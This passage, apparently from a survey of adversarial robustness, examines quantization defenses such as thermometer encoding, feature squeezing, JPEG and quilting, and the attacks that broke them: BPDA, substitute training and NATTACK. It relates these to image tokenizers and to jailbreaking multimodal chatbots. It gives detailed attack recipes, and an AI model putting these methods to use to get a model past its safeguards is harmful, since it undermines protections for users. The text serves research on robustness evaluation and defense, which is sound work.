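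Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this into an attack. If a defense passes an image through $Q$ before a classifier $f$, and $Q(x)$ is close to $x$, the attacker can use

$$\nabla_x f(Q(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=Q(\hat{x})}.$$

Their general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), allows any smooth function in place of $Q$ on the backward pass. Chen and colleagues used a weighted average of the codes $c_1, \dots, c_k$, in which nearer codes get more weight:

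$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_t c_t \, e^{-\alpha \lVert x - c_t \rVert}}{\sum_t e^{-\alpha \lVert x - c_t \rVert}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes $h$ more like real rounding but also flatter inside each cell, so the attacker has to choose an $\alpha$ that makes $h$ accurate enough without making its gradient too small to use.

Take the ten-level quantizer again, with a pixel at 0.57 and a budget of 8/255. Suppose the attacker wants to minimize the loss $(Q(x) - 1)^2$. At the start, $Q(x)$ is 0.55 and the loss is 0.2025. The true gradient is zero, but the straight-through gradient is $2 \times (0.55 - 1) = -0.9$, so the attacker should increase $x$. With a step size of 0.02, the pixel moves to 0.588. The output is still 0.55, so the loss and the straight-through gradient stay the same. A second step would take the pixel to 0.606, which the program trims to 0.601 to stay within the budget. This is still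 past the boundary at 0.6, so the output rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.1225.

The attack works because it keeps the unrounded pixel values between steps, so small changes add up even while the rounded values stay the same. Athalye and colleagues note that the substitute gradient is slightly wrong and that the attack often needs more steps than usual. They also found that the forward pass has to use the true quantizer. When they used the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was much weaker against one defense and failed completely against another.

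This attack often suits learned codebooks because their developers trained them with the same method. van den Oord and colleagues copied gradients past the lookup and added a penalty that keeps the encoder's output close to its code. They note that the copied gradient can push an embedding into a different cell on the next pass, which is what an attacker wants. *Generative Models* (2026) still presents gradient copying as the natural way to train these models. Text-space projection is applied to a finished model without such training, and the visual tokens may be far from the nearest word embeddings. The identity function could be a poor substitute for the projection there, so an attacker might do better with a weighted average.

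Attackers can also do without gradients. One method that Bengio and colleagues describe adds a random change $z$ to all inputs at once, subtracts the same change, and compares the losses. The estimated gradient for input $i$ is

$$\frac{L(x+z) - L(x-z)}{2z_i}.$$

In the example above, a change of 0.04 gives losses of 0.1225 and 0.2025 and an estimate of −1.0, close to the straight-through value. A change of 0.01 would have stayed inside the cell and left the loss unchanged. The probes may exceed the budget, since only the final image has to stay within it.

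### Signs that an attack has stalled

Researchers who test a quantized model need to know whether their attack failed because the model is robust or because the search got stuck. The second case is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it, including thermometer encoding. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They list five warning signs:

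- One-step attacks do better than attacks that take many steps. More steps should help, so the longer search has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget succeed less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class.
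- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successful attacks.

They warn that the list may not catch every case. The third sign is less conclusive for jailbreaks than for image classifiers. An attacker with an unlimited budget can always change what a picture shows, but there may be no picture that gets a well-trained model to comply with a given request, so a low success rate could reflect real robustness. For a quantized model, it would help to run the same attack with the quantizer removed. If the attack succeeds there but fails at every budget with the quantizer in place, the lookup may only be blocking the attacker's search.

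### A learned encoder in front of the quantizer

An image tokenizer rounds an encoder's output, not the pixels, so how far an attacker can move an embedding depends on the encoder.

Consider the two-coordinate codebook from earlier, with codes at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and an embedding at (1, 1). The embedding is one unit away from the boundary where the first coordinate equals 2. Suppose the encoder computes this coordinate from a patch of 14 by 14 pixels by adding up all 588 color values, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and suppose the second coordinate doesn't change. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 raises the values with positive weights and lowers the others. The coordinate then moves by

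$$588 \times 0.1 \times 0.031 \approx 1.8,$$

which takes the embedding well past the boundary. If the attacker changed each value by the same amount in a random direction, the coordinate would typically move by less than 0.1. A tokenizer can therefore be very stable under random noise and still change its codes under attack.

The width of the cells is not by itself a measure of robustness. If a developer multiplied the encoder's output and all the codes by ten, every cell would be ten times as wide, but each image would get the same code as before and attacks would be just as easy.

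Deep encoders can amplify small changes at each layer. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) studied image classifiers with quantized inner layers. It compared the first layer's outputs for clean and attacked versions of 128 images, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the two outputs closer together when the attack budget was small, but pushed them further apart when the budget exceeded about 3/255. The difference grew in deeper layers.

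In experiments by Lin and colleagues, quantization made classifiers less robust. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network without quantization kept 39.3% accuracy, while a 4-bit version kept 19.0%. Their accuracy on clean images differed by less than a point. Lin and colleagues then trained the networks with a penalty that discouraged each layer from amplifying changes. Accuracy under attack rose to 49.1% without quantization and 49.8% with 4 bits. Quantization added less than a point, so nearly all of the gain over the ordinary network came from making the layers less sensitive. Because a one-step attack is weak, the absolute figures are weak evidence of robustness to a stronger one.

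### What a guarantee needs

One kind of guarantee combines a limit on the encoder's sensitivity with a margin. The limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ such that the encoder $E$ always satisfies

$$\lVert E(x + \delta) - E(x) \rVert \le K \lVert \delta \rVert.$$

If $m$ is the distance from $E(x)$ to the nearest quantization boundary, the code can't change as long as $K \lVert \delta \rVert < m$. In the example above, $m$ is 1 and $K$ is 58.8 when the budget limits each color value, so the code can't change for budgets below 1/58.8, or about 4/255. This bound holds whatever search method the attacker uses, because it doesn't depend on gradients.

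It is hard to find a useful value of $K$ for real encoders. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but the bound grows quickly with depth. Twelve layers that could each double a change give a constant of 4,096. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that such bounds tend to be very loose for expressive networks. A loose bound may certify almost nothing even if the encoder is fairly stable in practice.

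Every code in the image also needs a sufficient margin. If each of 576 embeddings independently had a 99% chance of being far enough from a boundary, all of them would be safe in only about 0.3% of images. For the other images, the guarantee would have to cover how the language model responds when some codes change. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) explains a similar rule that applies to a whole classifier and doesn't require a quantizer. If every class score has Lipschitz constant $c$ and the top score leads by $d$, the label can't change within a distance of $d/(2c)$.

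Randomized smoothing avoids the need to bound the network's sensitivity. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the size of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same for any perturbation with an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) below

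$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. The proof works because small perturbations barely change the distribution of noisy images.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this method certified 49% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised that to 56% by adding adversarial training. This radius is small for an image attack. Changing every color value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 4/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 6.1.

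The theorem makes no assumptions about the classifier, so it applies equally with or without a quantizer. A quantizer could still help indirectly by making the classifier's answers more consistent under noise, which would raise $p_A$. To apply the theorem to a chatbot, the defender would have to reduce each reply to a label, such as "refused" or "complied", and run the model on many noisy copies of every image.

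### Random boundaries

The case for discretization as a certified defense is strongest when the boundaries are random. An attacker can look for pixels that lie close to a fixed boundary, but no pixel is close to every boundary that could be drawn at random.

Levine and Feizi's method draws a random threshold for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and $2\lambda$. If the threshold falls within the pixel range, it splits the range in two, and the method replaces the pixel with the middle of whichever part contains it. Otherwise, the pixel becomes 0.5. For $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, a change of size $|\delta_i|$ affects the result only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$. The chance that any pixel in the image changes its rounded value is therefore at most

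$$\frac{\sum_i |\delta_i|}{2\lambda} = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1}{2\lambda}.$$

The classifier's average output over all thresholds can't change by more than this. The rounding itself provides this guarantee. The thresholds for different pixels don't have to be independent, and digital images have only 256 levels per color, so the method can calculate the average exactly by checking every case. The earlier method that Levine and Feizi compare with theirs needed 100,000 noisy copies per image and had a small chance of error.

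On CIFAR-10, their method certified 36% accuracy at an L1 radius of 4, compared with 27% for the earlier method. The classifier that reached 36% was only 55% accurate on unmodified images. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a radius of 4 covers an attacker who changes up to 127 of an image's 3,072 color values by 8/255, but not one who changes all of them by that much.

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) presents a defense against attackers who can change every pixel. It adds Gaussian noise to each pixel, then replaces the pixel with the nearest of a few colors, usually chosen from the image itself. The classifier needs no retraining. A pixel close to one color will almost always round to that color, with or without a small perturbation. A pixel halfway between two colors will round to either at random,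 and a small perturbation changes the odds only slightly.

Their proof uses the KL divergence, a measure of how easily one could tell two probability distributions apart. Let $D$ be the divergence between the processed versions of the clean and attacked images, and let the margin be the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one. The correct label remains the most likely if

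$$D < \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{margin})^2.$$

Since the margin is at most 1, $D$ has to be below 0.5. With noise alone, the bound on $D$ is far higher, about 174 for an MNIST image with a budget of 0.1 and noise of 0.15. Rounding can only lower the divergence, because it discards information, and the reduction is largest when pixels lie close to the chosen colors.

They attacked the defense through a smooth approximation, averaging over many random draws to get a usable gradient. On MNIST, it kept 94.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, compared with 12.0% for the undefended network. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they found the following accuracies under attack, in percent:

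| Defense | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Rounding to 2 bits per color | 20.4 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| Noise only | 57.3 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Noise, then rounding | 56.0 | 46.0 | 29.4 |

Combining rounding with noise helped a lot at the larger budgets, but fixed rounding alone was almost useless. Accuracy also fell very low when Zhang and Liang removed the noise from their own method. The ImageNet attack took only ten steps, so a longer one might lower accuracy further.

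*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) similarly found that attacks combining BPDA with averaging had to distort images more to beat the randomized defenses than the fixed ones, but still succeeded.

 

The certificates for photographs are much weaker than these test results. On ImageNet, Zhang and Liang could certify a useful share of images only for budgets below 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 255, because their bound adds up the divergence over every pixel. The smallest possible change to an ordinary image file is 1 on that scale, so the guarantee covers no altered image that an attacker could save in that format.

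To get a similar guarantee for an image tokenizer, a developer would have to choose where to add the noise. If the noise is added to the pixels, Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers everything that follows, including the encoder and the codebook. If it is added to the embeddings, the theorem gives a radius in embedding space, and converting that to a pixel radius again requires a bound on the encoder's sensitivity. For the encoder in the example above, an embedding radius of 0.64 would protect against pixel changes of up to 0.64/58.8, or slightly less than 3/255. For a deep encoder with a constant in the thousands, the same radius would protect against only tiny pixel changes.

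## Thermometer encoding and its re-evaluation

Thermometer encoding is a quantization defense that did well in its inventors' own tests but later failed when other researchers attacked it. Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in *Thermometer Encoding* (ICLR 2018). They knew that ordinary attacks would work poorly on discrete inputs, so they built an attack specifically for their defense.

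### The linearity hypothesis

One of the inventors, Ian Goodfellow, had argued in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. Earlier researchers had thought of them as scattered blind spots. A linear unit multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by

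$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Each change is tiny, but the total grows with the number of inputs, as in the earlier example of an encoder that summed 588 color values.

If linearity is the cause, preventing the network from responding to each pixel in proportion to its brightness should make it more robust. Buckman and colleagues tried to do this by encoding the input pixels differently.

### How the encoding works

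With $l$ levels, a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 becomes a list of $l$ zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \ge k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At ten levels, a pixel value of 0.33 becomes 1110000000, because it exceeds the thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but none of the higher ones. A brighter pixel has more ones, like a thermometer with a higher column of mercury.

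Ordinary rounding would turn a pixel value of 0.33 into a single number, such as 0.3, and the network's first layer would multiply it by a single weight. The layer's response would change in equal steps as the pixel got brighter. With thermometer encoding, the layer has a separate weight for each threshold, so the steps can have any size and direction. A unit's response could change sharply when a pixel passes 0.3 and not at all when it passes 0.4. If the weights were equal, the result would be the same as with rounding.

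One-hot coding also gives each level its own weight, but it marks only the level that the pixel falls into, so 0.33 becomes 0001000000. This loses the order of the levels. The one-hot codes for 0.33 and 0.43 differ in two positions, and so do those for 0.33 and 0.93. With thermometer coding, the first pair differs in one position and the second in six, so similar colors get similar codes.

Thermometer encoding keeps as much information about a pixel as rounding to the same levels, and its quantization boundaries are in the same places. Chen and colleagues' objections to rounding photographs therefore apply to it too. For example, a pixel at 0.33 is only 0.03 above the threshold at 0.3, so an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can lower it to 0.299, which changes the code to 1100000000.

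### The inventors' attack

Buckman and colleagues' attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), searches over codes instead of pixel values. For each pixel, it gives a score, or logit, to every level within the perturbation budget. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one and feeds the network the weighted average of the codes. Because this average changes smoothly with the scores, the attack can use gradients to raise the scores of the levels that most mislead the classifier. It gradually concentrates the weight on each pixel's highest-scoring level and finally selects that level.

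For the pixel at 0.33, the attacker can reach only two codes, 1110000000 and 1100000000. An even mixture of them has 0.5 in the third position, a value no real image would produce.

They also used LS-PGA for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images until it classifies them correctly. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had given this method its standard form, which looks for network weights $\theta$ that minimize the loss under the worst perturbation:

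$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta) \Big].$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers run an attack and use the best perturbation it finds. Buckman and colleagues used seven steps of LS-PGA. The quality of the trained network therefore depended on the quality of the attack.

Reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from a previous best of 50.00% to 79.16%. On MNIST, where there was little room to improve, it rose from 93.20% to 94.30%. Without adversarial training, the encoding still kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Buckman and colleagues also saw improvements on two other datasets, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

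### The re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues defeated the defense shortly after the conference accepted it, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

The original paper already contained evidence that testing with LS-PGA overstated the thermometer network's robustness. In a black-box test, adversarial images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network cut the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, whereas LS-PGA had left it at 80%. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the network's true robust accuracy could not be above 67%.

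Athalye and colleagues then attacked the network with BPDA, which runs the real encoding forwards and a smooth substitute backwards. Their substitute was

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

For a pixel at 0.33, the substitute gives 0.23, 0.13 and 0.03 in the first three positions and zeros in the rest. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the real code, though the paper prints a function that rounds down, presumably by mistake. The first three entries rise and fall with the pixel's value, so the attacker can add up the network's gradients for those entries to decide whether to brighten or darken the pixel.

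They first reproduced the 80% figure with LS-PGA, so a faulty copy of the defense can't explain the difference in results. At a budget of 0.031, CIFAR-10 accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Network | Under LS-PGA | Under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Adversarial training alone | – | 50 |

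Without adversarial training, the encoding provided no measurable robustness. Accuracy was already down to 1% at half the budget. With adversarial training, the network kept 30%, which is 20 points less than a network with adversarial training and no encoding. (Their summary table gives 47% for the latter, which hardly changes the comparison.)

The two networks differed in both the encoding and the attack used to train them. Athalye and colleagues attribute the thermometer network's lower robustness to its training attack, LS-PGA, which was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one. They report no result for a thermometer network trained against BPDA, so the encoding itself may not have made adversarial training worse. Chen and colleagues' results with plain rounding suggest that the encoding would have made little difference, since rounding to eight or more levels barely changed the robustness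 of an adversarially trained network.

The linearity hypothesis is also hard to judge from these results. Buckman and colleagues found evidence that their networks had learned less linear decision boundaries. If so, reducing linearity did not make the networks robust. But a network's weights can also make its staircase response nearly linear, and how linear these networks remained at the scale of the perturbations can't be determined from the attack results alone.

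### Attacks that used only the outputs

Two other teams attacked thermometer encoding without computing gradients through it. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, used a gray-box attack, in which the attacker had partial access to the network. The attacker could submit images and see the logits, the network's raw scores for each class, but did not need to know its weights, its training data, or even that it had a defense.

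Their method trains a second, ordinary network to imitate the defended one. The attacker makes several copies of the images they want to attack, adds a different amount of random noise to each copy, and records the defended network's logits. They then train the substitute to give the same logits for the same noisy images. For $N$ images $x_i$ with noise $r_i$, and $K$ classes, the training loss is

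$$\frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \big( Z_j^{\text{defended}}(x_i + r_i) - Z_j^{\text{substitute}}(x_i + r_i) \big)^2.$$

The noise helps the substitute learn how the defended network's scores change around each image. Since the substitute has no quantizer, the attacker can follow its gradients and test the resulting images on the defended network. In a trial on an undefended MNIST network, attacks needed perturbations about twice as large when the substitute was trained without noise.

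Hashemi and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained thermometer network that Athalye and colleagues had built. They fooled it on all 100 images they tried, using four substitutes and taking about 69 seconds per image. The average perturbation had an L2 norm of 2.79.

This success rate can't be compared directly with the 30% accuracy under BPDA, because Hashemi and colleagues did not limit their attack to the 0.031 budget. Changing all 3,072 color values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, and their average perturbation was well above that. They also did not compare their network with one that had adversarial training alone. The experiment still shows that an attacker can get useful gradients for a quantized network without knowing how it quantizes.

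In their comparisons, weaker black-box attacks alone would have made the defense look very strong. One earlier method, which uses only the predicted class, fooled the network on 1% of images at 8/255. Even at 64/255, where people struggle to recognize the pictures, it succeeded on only 69%. Another method, which transfers images from four ordinary networks, reached at most 39%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, did keep to the 0.031 budget. Their attack uses only the classifier's output probabilities. It learns a probability distribution over perturbed images instead of adjusting one image. In each round, it draws 300 images from the distribution, measures the loss for each, and shifts the distribution towards those that came closest to fooling the classifier. Averaging over many images smooths out the jumps at quantization boundaries, so the attack doesn't need a usable gradient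 from the network.

The attack succeeded every time against thermometer encoding alone. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, the attack succeeded on 91.2% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly, leaving a robust accuracy of about 8%. The success rate against adversarial training alone was only 47.9%, leaving a robust accuracy of about 45%.

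The 30% figure from the re-evaluation was therefore also too high. When Li and colleagues ran BPDA on the combined defense, it succeeded 76.1% of the time, less often than their own attack, which had less information. The same warning sign had exposed LS-PGA. Against adversarial training alone, the two attacks had similar success rates, 46.9% and 47.9%, as expected if that defense doesn't rely on hiding its gradients.

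An attack that avoids gradients through the network can still be weak. ZOO, an older black-box method that estimates gradients from small changes to the input, fooled an undefended network on 99.3% of images but never fooled either thermometer network, probably because its small test changes rarely crossed a threshold. Another method, QL, succeeded 42.3% of the time against the combined defense. Li and colleagues raised this to 90.9% by changing how QL handled the budget, represented images and scaled the losses. Programming choices that might look routine therefore had a large effect on how robust the defense appeared.

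### An adaptive attack can be too weak

LS-PGA was an adaptive attack designed around the defense's discrete codes. Buckman and colleagues mistakenly treated LS-PGA's failures as evidence that no attack would succeed.

LS-PGA's weakness may come from feeding the network mixtures of codes, which real images never produce. Progress made on these mixtures may be lost when the attack finally picks a single level for each pixel. BPDA avoids this problem by using the real encoding on the forward pass.

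The inventors could have caught the problem with the results they already had. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Including the transferred images would have reduced the headline accuracy to at most 67%. That is still far too high, but the drop would have given them a reason to look for a better attack.

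Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attribute many failed defenses to the difficulty of evaluating them. The problem continued after researchers accepted the need for adaptive tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports successful attacks on thirteen published defenses whose inventors had tried to evaluate them adaptively. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how often such evaluations fail.

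### Quantizers behind a learned encoder

Thermometer encoding is easier to attack than a discrete image tokenizer in at least one respect. Its thresholds apply to single color values, so an attacker knows exactly which codes an allowed pixel change can produce. A tokenizer's codes each depend on many pixels, and the thermometer experiments don't show how much those pixels would have to change to make the tokenizer output a chosen code.

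A tokenizer also discards much more information than thermometer encoding does. Ten levels per color value preserve most of what is visible in a photograph, whereas a tokenizer like Chameleon's keeps only a tiny fraction of the raw data. This loss could erase many perturbations, but it could also make each changed code more harmful, because one code carries the content of a whole patch.

Thermometer encoding alone fell to 0%, so the combined defense's remaining robustness seems to have come from adversarial training. A developer who adds a quantizer to a multimodal model without adversarial training can't count on the same protection. However, an encoder trained on attacked images might learn to keep its embeddings away from quantization boundaries, which a fixed encoding of pixels can't do.

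The attacks would also have to change, because Hashemi and colleagues needed logits and Li and colleagues needed class probabilities, but a chatbot may return only text. An attacker with the model's weights could still make adversarial images on a version without the quantizer and test them on the quantized model. If those images worked better than a direct attack, the direct attack would be too weak to measure the model's robustness.

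## Other quantization and compression defenses for image classifiers

If thermometer encoding failed because of its unusual code, other quantizers might do better. Researchers have also tried plain rounding, codebooks fitted to the data, image compression, and quantizing values inside the network. Most of these defenses also failed against adaptive attacks, but a few cases held up better.

### Feature squeezing

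Feature squeezing uses quantization mainly to detect adversarial images. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argue that images give an attacker far more freedom than a classifier needs. They run the classifier on the original image and on several simplified copies. The predictions should be similar for an ordinary image, but simplifying an adversarial image should undo the attack in at least one copy and change the prediction.

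One squeezer reduces the bit depth. To keep $i$ bits per color value, it computes

$$x' = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i - 1)\,x\big)}{2^i - 1},$$

so 1 bit leaves only black and white, and 3 bits leave eight levels. The other squeezers smooth the image. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors. Smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels, which rounding preserves.

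If $g(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for an image $x$, and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are its squeezed copies, the detection score is

$$s(x) = \max_j \lVert g(x) - g(x_j) \rVert_1.$$

The score runs from 0, when all predictions agree, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class for the original and certain of a different class for a copy. The system rejects images that score above a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set to reject about 5% of ordinary images.

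"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" tested its detector with eleven attacks, none of which were designed to account for the squeezers. The detector caught 98.2% of the successful adversarial images on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet.

Quantization contributed little to the CIFAR-10 result. The best bit-depth squeezer alone caught 44.6% of the adversarial images, while a median filter alone caught 83.6%, nearly as many as the full detector. The full detector did worst against the simplest attack, which takes a single gradient step, catching 20.8% of those images on CIFAR-10 and 43.4% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack's larger perturbations survive squeezing.

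"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" advises against using a squeezer (a filter that simplifies the input, such as by reducing its bit depth) alone as a defense, because an attacker could exploit the squeezing itself. For example, an attacker could set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51, which looks like a plain gray image to a person. Rounding to 1 bit would then turn it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker had chosen.

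### How attackers got past the squeezers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks specifically for feature squeezing. Starting from an image $x$ with label $y$, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \, J(F(x'), y),$$

where $F$ gives the classifier's raw scores, $J$ is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards an error, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

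To get around the rounding, they ran the search on a network without it, checked after each step whether the rounded version of the current image also fooled the classifier, and repeated the search from several random starting points. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, with MNIST rounded to 1 bit and CIFAR-10 to 3 bits.

Rounding did force this attack to make larger changes, raising the average L2 distortion from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10. A median filter gave no such protection. With a 2 by 2 filter on CIFAR-10, the average distortion was 0.205.

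To beat a detector that combined both squeezers, He and colleagues followed the gradients for the original and smoothed copies, ignored those for the rounded copy, and kept only images that scored below the detection threshold. They again succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10, the latter equivalent to changing every color value by slightly less than 3/255. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images had a lower average detection score than the originals (0.168 versus 0.225), so a stricter threshold would also have rejected many ordinary images.

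The CIFAR-10 figures also suggest that rounding protected the classifier less than it seemed to. An adversarial image that passes the combined detector gets nearly the same prediction with and without rounding, so it should usually fool the rounded classifier too. But the attack on the combined detector needed less distortion than the attack on rounding alone (0.601 against 0.945), so the search against rounding alone must have missed many smaller perturbations.

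He et al. also tried a more sophisticated search over rounded images, which gives each pixel a probability distribution over the allowed levels and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities. On MNIST with 7 bits, where rounding hardly alters the image, this method needed an average distortion of 5.63 to fool the classifier, while the crude method needed only 1.33. LS-PGA, the attack introduced with thermometer encoding, also searched over discrete codes and was also weak.

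Xu and colleagues responded by running He and colleagues' attack on their own MNIST detector, which had a much stricter threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076) and a different classifier. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker needed a particular label. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit. In the successful images, the most heavily altered pixel changed by an average of 0.79 on a 0-to-1 scale. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3, at most 1% of attacks succeeded.

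The 1% figure is weak evidence of robustness at that budget. The attack minimizes the total change to an image, which often means changing some pixels a lot, and clipping can ruin a perturbation that depends on those pixels. An attack designed for the 0.3 limit might spread its changes differently. Chen and colleagues' attack, designed for that limit, reduced the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network with two-level rounding to 75.4%. Rounding alone was clearly not enough to hold attacks to 1%, but that network had no smoothing or detector, so the result doesn't show how often Xu and colleagues' full system would fail.

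Xu and colleagues then made the rounding threshold random, drawing it from a normal distribution centered on 0.5. The attacker's success rate without a pixel limit fell from 68% to 17%. It rose to 46.5% when the attacker prepared for three possible thresholds at once, although many of the resulting images were unrecognizable or looked suspicious.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that attackers did not even need to adapt their methods to the squeezers. They used standard attacks with stronger settings. One of these, the Carlini-Wagner attack, has a confidence parameter $\kappa$. If $Z_j(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for class $j$ and $t$ is the class the attacker wants, the attack tries to lower

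$$\max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} Z_j(x) - Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

This quantity stops falling only when class $t$ leads every other class by $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is small, the image barely crosses into the wrong class, and squeezing can easily push it back. The classifier still makes the same mistake after squeezing when $\kappa$ is large, so its predictions on the original and squeezed images agree and the detector accepts the image.

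Xu and colleagues used a confidence setting of $\kappa = 10$ for the Carlini-Wagner attack. At that setting, 32% of the attack images in Sharma and Chen's test got past the CIFAR-10 detector. At $\kappa = 50$, 96% did, and at $\kappa = 70$, all did. The average distortion rose from 0.27 to 1.42 and then to 2.83. A simpler attack that takes repeated gradient steps also reached 100%, with a largest change of about 18/255. On MNIST, the attacks that nearly always succeeded changed some pixels by more than 0.8.

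On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues defeated the detector with only small changes to the images. On MNIST, attackers seem to need large and often visible changes to defeat feature squeezing, which is consistent with the gap between black and white pixel values in those images.

### Bit depth, JPEG and image quilting

Bit-depth reduction by itself has also done poorly on color images. In Xu and colleagues' static tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 4-bit rounding averaged 44.8% accuracy over the eleven attacks. Under Chen and colleagues' adaptive attack at 2/255, an ordinary network with the same rounding had 6.7% accuracy, compared with 4.2% without it. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different networks, but almost none of the apparent benefit remained under the adaptive attack.

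JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and quantizes the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds fine detail more coarsely than broad shapes, so it should remove many small perturbations. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which even very heavy JPEG compression undid at most 30% of successful one-step attacks at 16/255.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression with three other defenses on ImageNet photographs. The first averages predictions over random crops. The second, total variance minimization, keeps a random half of the pixel values and fills in the rest with the smoothest image that fits the kept values. The third, image quilting, rebuilds the photograph from small patches of other photographs.

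Quilting is a form of patch quantization with a very large codebook. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from unaltered training images. For each part of a new image, their method picks one of the nearest patches in the collection, then joins the chosen patches along seams that hide their edges. The stronger version picks at random from the ten nearest. They reasoned that the rebuilt image contains only pixels that no attacker has modified. Text-space projection has a similar rationale, but in both cases the attacker can still influence which codebook entries the quantizer chooses.

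Guo and colleagues mainly tested two kinds of attacker. One had the network's weights but did not know about the transformation, and the other built the adversarial images on a different network. They judged bit-depth reduction and JPEG weak even against an attacker who had the weights of a network retrained on transformed images. Total variance minimization, quilting and cropping did better, and the network classified up to about 50% of adversarial images correctly. When the attacker had only a different network, retraining on quilted images protected against 80% to 90% of attacks. They concluded that a strong transformation should be random and hard to differentiate.

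Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated these defenses with attacks that accounted for the transformations, and reported that each defense could be bypassed. For bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, they used BPDA with the identity function. For cropping, they averaged gradients over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. They combined both techniques for total variance minimization and quilting. In the original paper, the strongest defenses had kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest perturbation size. At that size, the new attack reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label every time. The perturbations had an L2 norm of about 1% of the image's norm.

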